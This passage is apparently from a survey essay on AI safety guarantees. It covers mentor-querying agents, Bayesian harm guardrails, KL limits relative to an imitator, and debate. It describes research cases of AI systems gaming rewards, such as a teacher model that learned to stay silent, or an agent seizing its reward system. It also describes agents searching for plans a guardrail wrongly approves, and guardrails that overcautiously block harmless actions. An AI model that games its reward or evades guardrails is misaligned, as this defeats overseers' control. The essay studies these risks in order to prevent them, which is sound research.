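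Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is probably right, but isolation can fail, so an author who relies on it should estimate how often it does. If one run in 100,000 has an open connection, a developer should expect about ten such runs in a million. The damage in those ten runs depends on how the agent behaves at that stage of its training, long before any limit.

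## Joint bounds on harm and on human help

An agent that asks its mentor before every action is as safe as the mentor, but it saves nobody any work. A safety proof for an agent that can ask for help is therefore of little use unless it also bounds how often the agent asks. Both bounds must hold for the same agent with the same settings. They should also cover its whole lifetime, because the agent could fall into a trap at any step.

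### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues study an agent that tries to act as its mentor would. Earlier theory on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. Their agent learns while it works, in an environment that never restarts.

The agent begins with a set of models of the mentor and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the mentor act. At each step it does the following:

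1. It ranks the models by probability. It keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the models ranked above it.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the mentor to choose.

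Suppose α is 0.1 and four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. The agent keeps only the top two, because the third model's 8% is less than a tenth of the top three's combined 98%. Suppose also that the top model gives a 70% probability that the mentor goes left and 30% that the mentor goes right, while the second model gives 50% for each. The lowest probabilities are then 50% for left and 30% for right. The agent takes each action with that probability and asks the mentor for help the remaining 20% of the time.

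If the top model is the true one, the agent goes right 36% of the time, which is 1.2 times the mentor's 30%. It goes right by its own choice 30% of the time, and the other 6% comes from the 20% of the time when it asks the mentor, who goes right in 30% of those cases. In general, as long as the agent keeps the true model, it is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the mentor to take any given action, where θ is its chance of asking at that step.

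Let w be the prior weight of the true mentor model and A the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove three bounds that matter here:

- **Keeping the truth.** With probability at least 1 − α/w, the agent keeps the true model at every step of its life.
- **Asking.** The expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most S = A × (24/w + 12)/α³.
- **Unlikely events.** Suppose an event would have probability P over t steps if the mentor always acted. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the imitator keeps the true model, is at most about t²S divided by the cube of ln(t²S/27P).

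The last bound also requires that the world and the mentor respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The cubes come from how the agent learns. The proof first bounds the sum of squared disagreements between the kept models, counting only steps where the agent sees the mentor act. Each step is one of these with probability θ, which adds a third factor of θ. Like BoMAI's bound on the sum of squares, this bound allows infinitely many requests, but it limits the expected number in the first T steps to S^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so the share of steps with a request goes to zero.

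Lowering α tightens one of the first two bounds and loosens the other. Making α ten times smaller cuts the permitted chance of losing the true model tenfold, but makes the bound on asking for help a thousand times larger.

### Three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the imitator with a travel agency. The mentor recommends restaurants to three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the mentor says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 possible models of the mentor. There are 17 actions, made up of the 16 combinations of features and doing nothing when no client needs a restaurant. A client quits once the record of recommendations fits some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own.

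With α = 10^-14, the agent asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. After 1,000 steps of one run, the kept models assigned probabilities from 11% to 44% to one recommendation for the second client, so the agent used the lowest, 11%.

The agent asked for help on 1.5% of steps, but this figure makes it look slightly more independent than it was, because on five steps in eight no client needs anything and all the models agree. It asked for help with about 4% of the actual recommendations, which still saves the mentor a lot of work.

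The theorem on asking gives a very different number. With a uniform prior, w is 1/531,441 and S is about 2 × 10^50. Since θ³ can't exceed 1, the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 for any agent. The bound would begin to rule something out only after about 2 × 10^50 steps. It is finite and explicit, but for any run people could carry out, it is no more informative than a bare limit.

Most of the excess comes from α³, and a less cautious α doesn't fix it. If α were 1% of w, the chance of losing the true model would be at most 1%, but S would still be about 3 × 10^31. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and are unsure whether it can be improved. As a remedy, they suggest letting the mentor act alone for the first N steps and treating the resulting probabilities as the new prior. If the true model then had a weight of 0.9 and α were 0.009, S would be about 900 million,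 which is large but no longer absurd. The number of steps needed depends on the models. If half of them make a confident wrong prediction, one step nearly doubles the true model's weight, but if only one model errs at each step, the weight barely changes.

In the same toy run, the chance that the agent ever drops the true model is at most 1 in 190 million. Some clients always insist on a restaurant with a Michelin star. The mentor would never send them anywhere else, and neither will an agent that keeps the true model. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee against this kind of harm from the first step.

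It gives almost none for harms that the mentor merely makes unlikely, such as giving the wrong mixture to a client who wants variety. Over 32,768 steps, the bound on unlikely events falls below 1 only if P is smaller than about 10^(-2.7 × 10^19). A better bound on asking wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the proof multiplies the factors 1 + θ from all the steps. If the values of θ sum to 487, as the experiment suggests, the product is at least 2^487, or about 10^146.

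The experiment measures the amount of help well, while the theorem bounds it only weakly. No client quit in the experiment's 20 runs, but at 95% confidence that is still compatible with a chance of up to 14% per run that one quits. Someone building such an agent could reasonably rely on the experiment for the number of requests and on the theorem for protection against never-events. Quoting the theorem as a guarantee of few requests would be misleading. An author should put plausible numbers into every bound before calling it a finite-time guarantee.

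### A pessimist that can outdo its mentor

An imitator is at best about as good as the person it imitates. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reward-seeking agent that can do better. The agent selects its world-models from most to least probable until their total probability reaches β. (This β is unrelated to BoMAI's memory penalty.) It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

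To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. It asks when the mentor's expected reward under those two models exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when that worst-case value is zero.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Suppose a world-model matches the true world exactly until some disaster occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Before the disaster, it predicts the same observations as the true model, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. If β is high enough to include this model, any plan that causes the disaster has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan, or asks a human for help if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

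The probability that the agent ever causes the disaster for the first time on its own is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior weight of this disaster model. Bounding the risk at 1% requires 1 − β to be 10^-8 if the prior weight is one in a million, and about 10^-32 if it is 2^-100. Nobody has to describe the disaster to the agent, and the same 1% covers all disasters whose models have at least that prior weight. However, the proof requires the set of world-models to include every model up to some level of computational complexity, so that the disaster models are among them.

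This bound covers the agent's whole life, but the results about help and reward are only limits, as they were for Mentee. The chance of asking goes to zero and the agent's value becomes at least the mentor's, with no rate for either. This reverses the order that Christiano worried about, since safety comes first and when the agent becomes useful is unknown. Raising β makes the agent more inclined to ask for help, since a larger set of models can only lower the worst-case value.

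The theorem also limits the agent's usefulness, because it covers unprecedented events of every kind, including good ones. The agent is as reluctant to contact a new supplier as it is to cause a simple new disaster, until the mentor has contacted that supplier once. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In the paper's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run.

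Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds on performance, but they knew of none for agents in environments this general. They also cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which the most extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

### Rates for both, in a small world

Kosoy had already proved explicit bounds on regret and requests together by assuming a much simpler world. Her agent knows that one of N hypotheses is true, and each hypothesis has finitely many states and actions. The mentor, whom she calls an advisor, must be "sane", meaning that the mentor never enters a trap and, in every state, takes an action that is best in the long run with probability greater than ε.

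The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action in that state under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If so, the action is safe, because a sane mentor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent delegates the step to the mentor. It discards any hypothesis whose probability drops below a threshold, so that it doesn't keep delegating because of remote possibilities.

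Her regret compares the agent with the best possible policy from the beginning, so traps count in full. Let H be the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which each step counts less than the one before. With regret scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound is

C × (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1) / H)^(1/4),

where t measures the cost of an error the agent can recover from, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

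Suppose C is 1, with ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 10. The bound then drops to 0.1 at a horizon of about 5 × 10^12 steps, or 160,000 years at one step per second. Under a companion bound, the agent has at most a 20% chance of making more than 8.4 million requests for help over its life at that horizon. That is fewer than two requests per million steps, so the agent needs very little help relative to its workload. But the horizon is enormous for a choice among ten hypotheses, and twenty hypotheses would require one about 80 times longer.

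The mentor doesn't have to be good, but it must sometimes take the best action, so the comparator in Kosoy's bound excludes actions that no human would ever think of. It is still far stronger than Cohen and Hutter's, because the agent can learn to do much better than its mentor. For example, a mentor who takes the best action a tenth of the time gets ten steps in a row right about once in ten billion attempts, but the agent can learn to get all ten right.

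### When an agent has to keep asking

Real agents seldom meet exactly the same situation twice, so they can't learn the right action for each one separately. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, the extra risk of copying it in another is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. They call this *local generalization*. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also right for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

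In their model, an agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of all the payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only by asking the mentor.

Their first theorem shows that if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than time, then in the worst case the regret goes to 1, so the agent almost surely causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

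The proof uses a case where advice about one situation helps only in nearby situations. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 20,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and a coin toss decides which. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where it has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million steps learns the safe action in at most 5% of the sections. In the rest it guesses, and is wrong half the time. No single mistake is very dangerous, but the agent has only about a 0.3% chance of getting through the million steps without a catastrophe. To get the limit, the proof lets the number of sections grow faster than the number of requests for help but more slowly than the number of steps.

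This can happen only because the mentor's policy might be any pattern of safe actions across the sections. Plaut and colleagues show that the problem goes away if the policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the usual sense. One measure of learnability is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations in which policies from the class can produce every combination of two actions. Policies of the form "act if the reading is above some threshold" have dimension 1, while the class in the counterexample has dimension 20,000. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations aren't too concentrated in small regions. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the proof needs a stricter condition.

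The agent that achieves this keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor. It normally follows a policy drawn according to these weights. But it asks the mentor for help when the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor, when asked, chose the action the agent is about to take. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

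For situations described by n numbers, the extra risk of catastrophe over a run of T steps falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of requests for help grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million steps with n = 1 give an extra risk of 1% and requests on 10% of steps. With n = 10, they give an extra risk of 52% and requests on 72% of steps. The theorem is about safety alone, so an agent that avoids catastrophe as well as the mentor but gets nothing else done would satisfy it.

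### Reward and requests together

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with traps, with both regret and requests for help growing more slowly than time. The next year, Plaut and colleagues proved in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, even with infinitely many states.

The agent and the mentor run separately from the same starting point, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. The proof splits this regret into two parts, one for the agent reaching worse states than the mentor and one for the agent acting worse in the states it reaches. Because the agent never sees payoffs, the earlier safety guarantee holds for every admissible definition of catastrophe at once. The proof can therefore count drifting into worse states as the catastrophe. A deviation can reduce the reward at every later step,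 so the total regret is at most T + 1 times the catastrophe regret.

Both regret and requests grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. Dividing by T gives an average of T^(−1/(2n+2)).

| Dimension n | Growth of regret and requests | Extra steps for a tenfold lower average | Average at 10^6 steps | Average at 10^12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10^4 times as many | 3% | 0.1% |
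| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10^6 times as many | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10^22 times as many | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 10^202 times as many | 93% | 87% |

The averages apply both to the reward lost per step and to the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. With one or two dimensions, they could be low enough to interest a buyer. With ten, the agent still asks on more than a quarter of steps after a trillion steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest that an initial set of recorded mentor decisions might help a great deal, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

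The safety requirement doesn't seem to cause the slow rate. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko, who assumed in 2012 that the agent can recover from every error, got a regret bound with the same exponent. These are upper bounds, so either kind of agent may do better in practice. But adding traps and a mentor leaves the exponent in the bound unchanged, and the main burden safety adds is the demand on the mentor's time.

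### Computing cost and better rivals

None of these bounds includes computing cost, which Christiano's definition of competitiveness puts first.

| Agent | Harm | Human help | Comparator | Main computing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator, Cohen and colleagues | Finite-time bounds | Finite-time bound, empty in the toy run | The mentor | Updating every model of the mentor |
| Pessimist, Cohen and Hutter | Whole-life bound | Limit only | The mentor, as a minimum | Finding the best worst-case plan over many world-models |
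| Delegator, Kosoy | Part of regret | Explicit rate, unknown constant | The best possible policy | Solving every hypothesis, so only small worlds |
| 2024 agent, Plaut and colleagues | Explicit rate | Explicit rate | The mentor, on safety only | Weighting a large list of policies |
| 2025 agent, Plaut and colleagues | Part of regret | Explicit rate | The mentor | Weighting an even finer list |

The travel agency example is easy to compute because the twelve features are independent, so the agent can track them one at a time. A general set of half a million models wouldn't break up this way. Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only with very simple sets of models, and they hope that approximations will preserve its safety. Cohen had the same hope for BoMAI, and it has the same weakness, because the safety proof depends on the disaster model being in the set. An approximation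 that drops unlikely models to save computation would drop the disaster model early.

Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference partly for this reason, but their agents must keep a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class. In the 2024 paper, the list can have up to (41/e)^d entries, where d is the VC dimension and e is the permitted error. With n = 1 and a million steps, e is 1/10,000. The list then has at most 410,000 entries if d is 1, which a computer can handle, but the limit rises to about 10^56 if d is 10. According to the 2025 paper, its algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because computing such a list takes so much computer time. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how far a new situation is from familiar ones, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly.

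Rivals that outperform the mentor are a separate problem. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a rival system earns 0.1 more per step than the mentor. The 2025 agent's average regret relative to the mentor goes to zero, but its guarantee still allows it to earn 0.1 less per step than the rival forever, because it learns only from the mentor's choices. Cohen and Hutter's agent may surpass its mentor, but nobody has proved by how much. Only Kosoy's comparator would cover the rival, and her theorem requires a mentor who sometimes makes the rival's best moves.

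In the more recent *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a learner buys answers from experts and learns to correct them. The regret bound assumes that the best correction for each expert is a fixed linear rule. It counts both poor decisions about when to buy and the prediction errors made while learning the corrections, which puts help and performance on one scale. Plaut and colleagues kept regret and requests separate because they saw no clear way to choose how much regret a request should count for. A buyer who knows what an hour of the mentor's time costs can often make that choice.

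### Doing without the mentor

A company that runs a million copies of an agent may not be able to give each one a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step it either follows this policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstains and gets 0.

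The agent never acts in a situation further than ln T from the familiar ones. It divides the remaining situations into small cells and acts in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm. This can work only because similar situations have similar rewards, which limits how bad a first mistake can be near the familiar situations. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no agent can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero.

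The regret bound for ordinary situations grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), with a further term for situations beyond the limit. An agent that always abstains loses at most 1 per step, so the bound is informative only once its average per step is below 1. If all constants are 1 and the further term is ignored, this takes about 24 million steps for n = 1 and about 10^390 for n = 10. The second figure is so large almost entirely because of the logarithms, which people tend to leave out when they compare exponents.

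Liaw and Plaut also point out that no error in their model is irreparable for every run length T. A loss of one million is ruinous over a thousand steps, but it adds only 0.001 to the average regret over a billion. For the same reason, the distance within which the agent experiments grows with T, so an agent tuned for a longer run can take larger risks from the start. That may suit a buyer counting money over many years, but it would not suit the patient of a surgical robot, one of the uses Liaw and Plaut have in mind.

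## Guardrails that estimate the chance of harm from data

An agent that asks a mentor for help has to decide for itself when to ask, whereas a *guardrail* is a separate program that checks each action an agent proposes. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes a guardrail that estimates whether an action is likely to cause harm and rejects it if so. Developers don't have to change the agent, but they lose any useful actions the guardrail blocks by mistake, which can be many when it has little data.

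A guardrail needs a threshold C, the highest chance of harm allowed for one action. Even with perfect estimates, the total chance of harm over T actions can be nearly T × C. Keeping the total below 1% over a million actions requires a C of one in 100 million, and at that level even slight doubt about an action's safety is enough to block it.

### A cautious choice among hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the guardrail can consult an oracle that calculates exact Bayesian probabilities. Each hypothesis assigns each action a probability of harm, and the true hypothesis has a prior weight w above zero.

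The simplest guardrail would average the chance of harm over all the hypotheses. But if the true hypothesis has a weight of 1% and predicts that harm is certain, while all the others predict no harm, the average is only 1%. A cautious guardrail needs to give more importance to the hypotheses that predict harm.

Suppose first that the data are independent samples from a fixed source, such as the records of randomly chosen patients. If no two hypotheses are equivalent, the weight of the true one approaches 1. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's current weight by the chance of harm it predicts, picks the hypothesis with the largest product, and uses that hypothesis's prediction as its estimate. With probability 1, this estimate eventually stays at or above the true chance of harm, because once the true hypothesis has the largest weight, another hypothesis can match or exceed its product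 only by predicting at least as high a chance of harm.

Before that time, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 5% and predicts a 50% chance of harm, so the product of the two is 0.025. A rival theory with the other 95% of the weight that predicts a 3% chance has a product of 0.0285. The guardrail uses the theory with the larger product, so it estimates 3%. Once the true theory's weight has risen to 60%, the guardrail gives the correct estimate of 50%. The theorem puts no bound on how long this takes, so its guarantee holds only in the limit.

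The estimate can also be far too high. Suppose the truth has a weight of 99.9% and predicts a one in a million chance of harm, while a rival with a weight of 0.1% predicts a 10% chance. The rival's product is about a hundred times larger, so the guardrail's estimate is 10%. More data will usually correct this. But if the truth predicts no chance of harm, its product is zero, and any rival that predicts some harm has a larger product until the data rule it out completely.

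### Data that the agent influences

An agent's actions usually affect what it observes, so its data aren't independent samples. If two hypotheses differ only about what a button does, and the agent never presses it, its data will never favor one over the other. The weight on the true hypothesis may therefore never approach 1.

The true hypothesis's weight is still unlikely to fall far below its starting value. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival hypothesis is that it always lands heads. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/2, so 1 divided by the truth's weight is 2. After one toss, this number is 3 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, which averages to 2 again. Bengio and colleagues prove that, on average, this number never rises when the truth generates the data. By Ville's inequality, if the truth starts with weight w, the chance that its weight ever falls below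 δ × w is at most δ. For example, if the truth starts with a weight of 1%, there is at most a 5% chance that its weight ever falls below 0.05%.

The guardrail for this setting keeps the most plausible hypotheses, using the same rule as the imitator that asks for help. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses. The guardrail's estimate is the highest chance of harm that any kept hypothesis predicts. If α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never too low for any action.

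This finite-time guarantee holds from the first action, although somebody still has to guess w. For an agent that takes T actions, it limits the total chance of harm to T × C + δ. It does not limit how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks. A blocked action also produces no data, so a false hypothesis about its dangers may never be corrected. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior.

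The rule also helps with the problem that BoMAI's memory penalty was meant to solve. Suppose one hypothesis defines harm by what actually happens and another by what the records show. While the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish them. But for small α, the guardrail probably keeps both until the records first fail. So if the first hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

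### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a *bandit*, a standard toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. Their bandit has ten arms, each with a random, known subset of ten features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and each actual reward is that average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any reward above a threshold makes the bandit explode. An episode lasts up to 25 steps but ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail blocks every arm.

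There are 1,024 possible lists, so the exact Bayesian calculation is easy. The experiment covered 10,000 episodes for each guardrail, with several values of C:

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true list | Near zero at low C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averages over all lists | None at low C, frequent at higher C | Generally lower than with the true list known |
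| Keeps plausible lists, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely blocks anything | Higher up to a point, then lower at C = 0.1 as early explosions end episodes |
| Keeps plausible lists, middling α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
| Keeps plausible lists, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost everything, even at higher C |
| Picks the largest product | Few | Low |

The guardrail that uses the true chance of harm does badly at C = 0.1 because the risk accumulates across actions. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of episodes would end in one.

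We can see why a low α is so costly by working out what happens before the agent has any data. The explosion threshold is the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, which works out to about 4.1. With C = 0.1, the guardrail then blocks an arm if any list it keeps includes at least three of that arm's features. All the lists start with equal weight, so the guardrail keeps 1/α of them, up to the full 1,024. If it breaks ties at random, it blocks the following share of arms on average:

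| Setting | Lists kept | Arms blocked before any data |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 1 | 47% |
| α = 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| α = 0.1 | 10 | 91% |
| α = 0.01 | 100 | 95% |
| α = 0.00004 | 1,024 | 95% |

A guardrail given the true list would also block 47% of the arms, but it would block the right ones. Averaging over all the lists blocks 62%. Only the last row comes with a guarantee, a 95% chance that the estimates are never too low. At that setting, the guardrail blocks all ten arms at the first step in 57% of episodes, so the agent never acts in those episodes.

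How quickly data reduce this caution also depends on α. Suppose the true list and a rival start with equal weight, and their predictions for some arm differ by 1. Each pull of that arm adds half a nat of evidence for the true list on average. The guardrail drops the rival after about 4 pulls if α is 0.1, 9 if it is 0.01, and 20 if it is 0.00004. With the smallest α, the agent would spend most of a 25-step episode ruling out a single rival.

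A larger α often works better than its guarantee implies. In a separate test with random actions, the estimates were high enough much more often than the guaranteed rate, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. Developers should therefore measure errors on dangerous actions separately.

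### What more computing power could improve

No real system has such an oracle. A co-author who posted *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* on the Alignment Forum expected most readers there to object that getting the oracle is the hard part, and agreed with that objection.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads this research, hopes to approximate the oracle with neural networks. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he set the goal that more computing power should bring greater assurances about safety. He later wrote, in a text about the oracle paper, that a network's estimates can approach the exact Bayesian probabilities as computing power grows, and that this convergence requires "only" unlimited computing power, not unlimited data.

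This hope also underlies the Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes. The system would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and measures such as a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world are meant to keep it that way. Better estimates would make it both a safer guardrail and a more useful research tool, which is the kind of match between safety and usefulness that Christiano asked for.

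But more computing power brings the network closer to the exact Bayesian answer, which can be too cautious. The bandit experiment used exact probabilities, and the guardrail with a low α still blocked almost everything. Only more data or a better prior could have fixed that. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* has a similar gap, because its limit result applies only if a guardrail built on the ideal predictor is already safe enough.

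The harm bounds are proved for exact probabilities and a set of hypotheses that contains the truth, but they have not been proved for neural networks. Bengio and colleagues think the plan is feasible because of progress on training networks to approximate Bayesian probabilities. They also say finding the set of kept hypotheses is much harder than approximating the probabilities. In the bandit, the 95% guarantee depends on hypotheses with weights as low as 0.005%, which a network can miss while being very accurate on average.

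The agent might also learn to exploit the network's errors. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. An agent that picks a plan at random will rarely benefit, but one that searches through a million dangerous plans will find about a hundred that pass. Correcting for such errors is another of the paper's open problems.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the Scientist AI. LawZero has since published a formal safety case in which it argues that the system's predictor can honestly predict agents and their actions without becoming an agent itself. LawZero notes that the argument addresses only one risk. A good argument that the predictor has no hidden goals would remove one reason to distrust its estimates, but it wouldn't show whether they are accurate enough to use as a guardrail, or how many useful actions that guardrail would block.

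(Blocking an action need not stop the agent's work. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, a mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold.)

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models already restrain agents in another way. They first train a model to imitate human text, then train it further to maximize a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the imitator's, averaged over the actions the agent takes. If the agent always takes an action that the imitator takes one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. If the imitator would never take the action, the divergence is infinite.

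This would be a strong safeguard if it compared the agent with the trusted people themselves, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can fail when it compares the agent with a learned imitator. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time because of its uncertainty. The imitator is still very good, since the people's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. Yet an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the people.

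Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more prior weight. The theorem covers situations that have never occurred before. For every model of the people, there is another model that behaves identically until some event E happens, then follows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. If the second model's program is Δ bits longer, its prior weight is at least 2^-Δ times that of the first. No amount of data from before E changes this ratio, because both models make the same predictions until then.

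When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives the reward-maximizing policy a weight of at least roughly 2^-Δ. The agent can adopt that policy and add at most Δ bits of divergence from the imitator in total, however long it runs afterwards. Δ is small if the event, the reward and one further number in the proof are all simple to describe. If Δ is 100 bits, the added divergence is at most about 69 nats. A developer who allowed 0.001 nats per action over a million actions would have allowed 1,000 nats in total.

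Cohen and Hutter's pessimist was cautious because of the same kind of hypothesis, in which everything changes after some new event. In this case, the agent can exploit the imitator's uncertainty to get more reward.

More training data hardly helps. It makes simple events less likely to be new, so E takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that goes to infinity. This is consistent with the convergence of Bayesian prediction, which limits the imitator's errors on data that the people generate. After E, the agent chooses the actions, and it can seek out those that the imitator is wrong about.

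Whether this is dangerous depends on the reward. If an agent can get nearly maximal reward only by taking control of the reward system, the theorem allows it to do so even if the people it was meant to resemble never would.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a base model that only predicts text, served as the imitator and played the student. Another model scored the sentiment of each student reply, and that score was the teacher's reward. The experiment set a strict limit on the total KL divergence over an episode of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), instead of the usual penalty for each token.

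With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to output nothing. The student then also output nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. The teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of these empty exchanges. It used most of the 20 nats at the start, and continuing the silence then used very few. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same behavior and partly succeeded.

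An agent with a 10-nat allowance can always do something that the imitator would do only once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing when a student writes something like "I didn't want to bother you", so the agent was probably further from real people than from the imitator. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model's over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

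Making the conversation longer without raising the total limit left empty replies about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. Developers should look at the total limit, because 20 nats looks strict when averaged to only 0.08 per token.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, push an imitator into simple behavior unlike a human's. It doesn't test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general, because silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

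### An imitator that leaves out what people might never do

The proposed remedy is to measure the agent's divergence from the imitator that asks for help. As long as that imitator keeps the true model, the lowest probability it uses for each action is never higher than the probability that the people would take it. The agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the people. If the people would never take some action, no finite limit allows the agent to take it.

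Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". As with the original imitator, the drawback is that when the kept models make different predictions, there may be no policy close enough to the imitator, so the agent must be free to refuse to act and, ideally, to ask a human for help.

Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. One start might be to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. They also expect the limit to reduce what a very capable agent could achieve, since no human might try some of the best strategies. They aim for an agent that is "decently" superhuman without being catastrophic,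 and a rival without such a limit may be able to offer more.

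## Debate: limits in computing power instead of time

*Debate* is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can't check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests having two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that said the most true and useful things. Developers train both systems to win. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the systems should learn to be honest.

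Debate was meant to be competitive from the start. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would reach an *equilibrium*, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy, and that the debaters would then be about as strong as AI systems trained without safety measures. The theory behind debate also uses a limit, in which the debaters' computing power grows without bound, and its guarantees apply only once training has reached equilibrium.

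### What unlimited debaters can prove

The 2018 analysis replaces the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal debaters produce the right answer.

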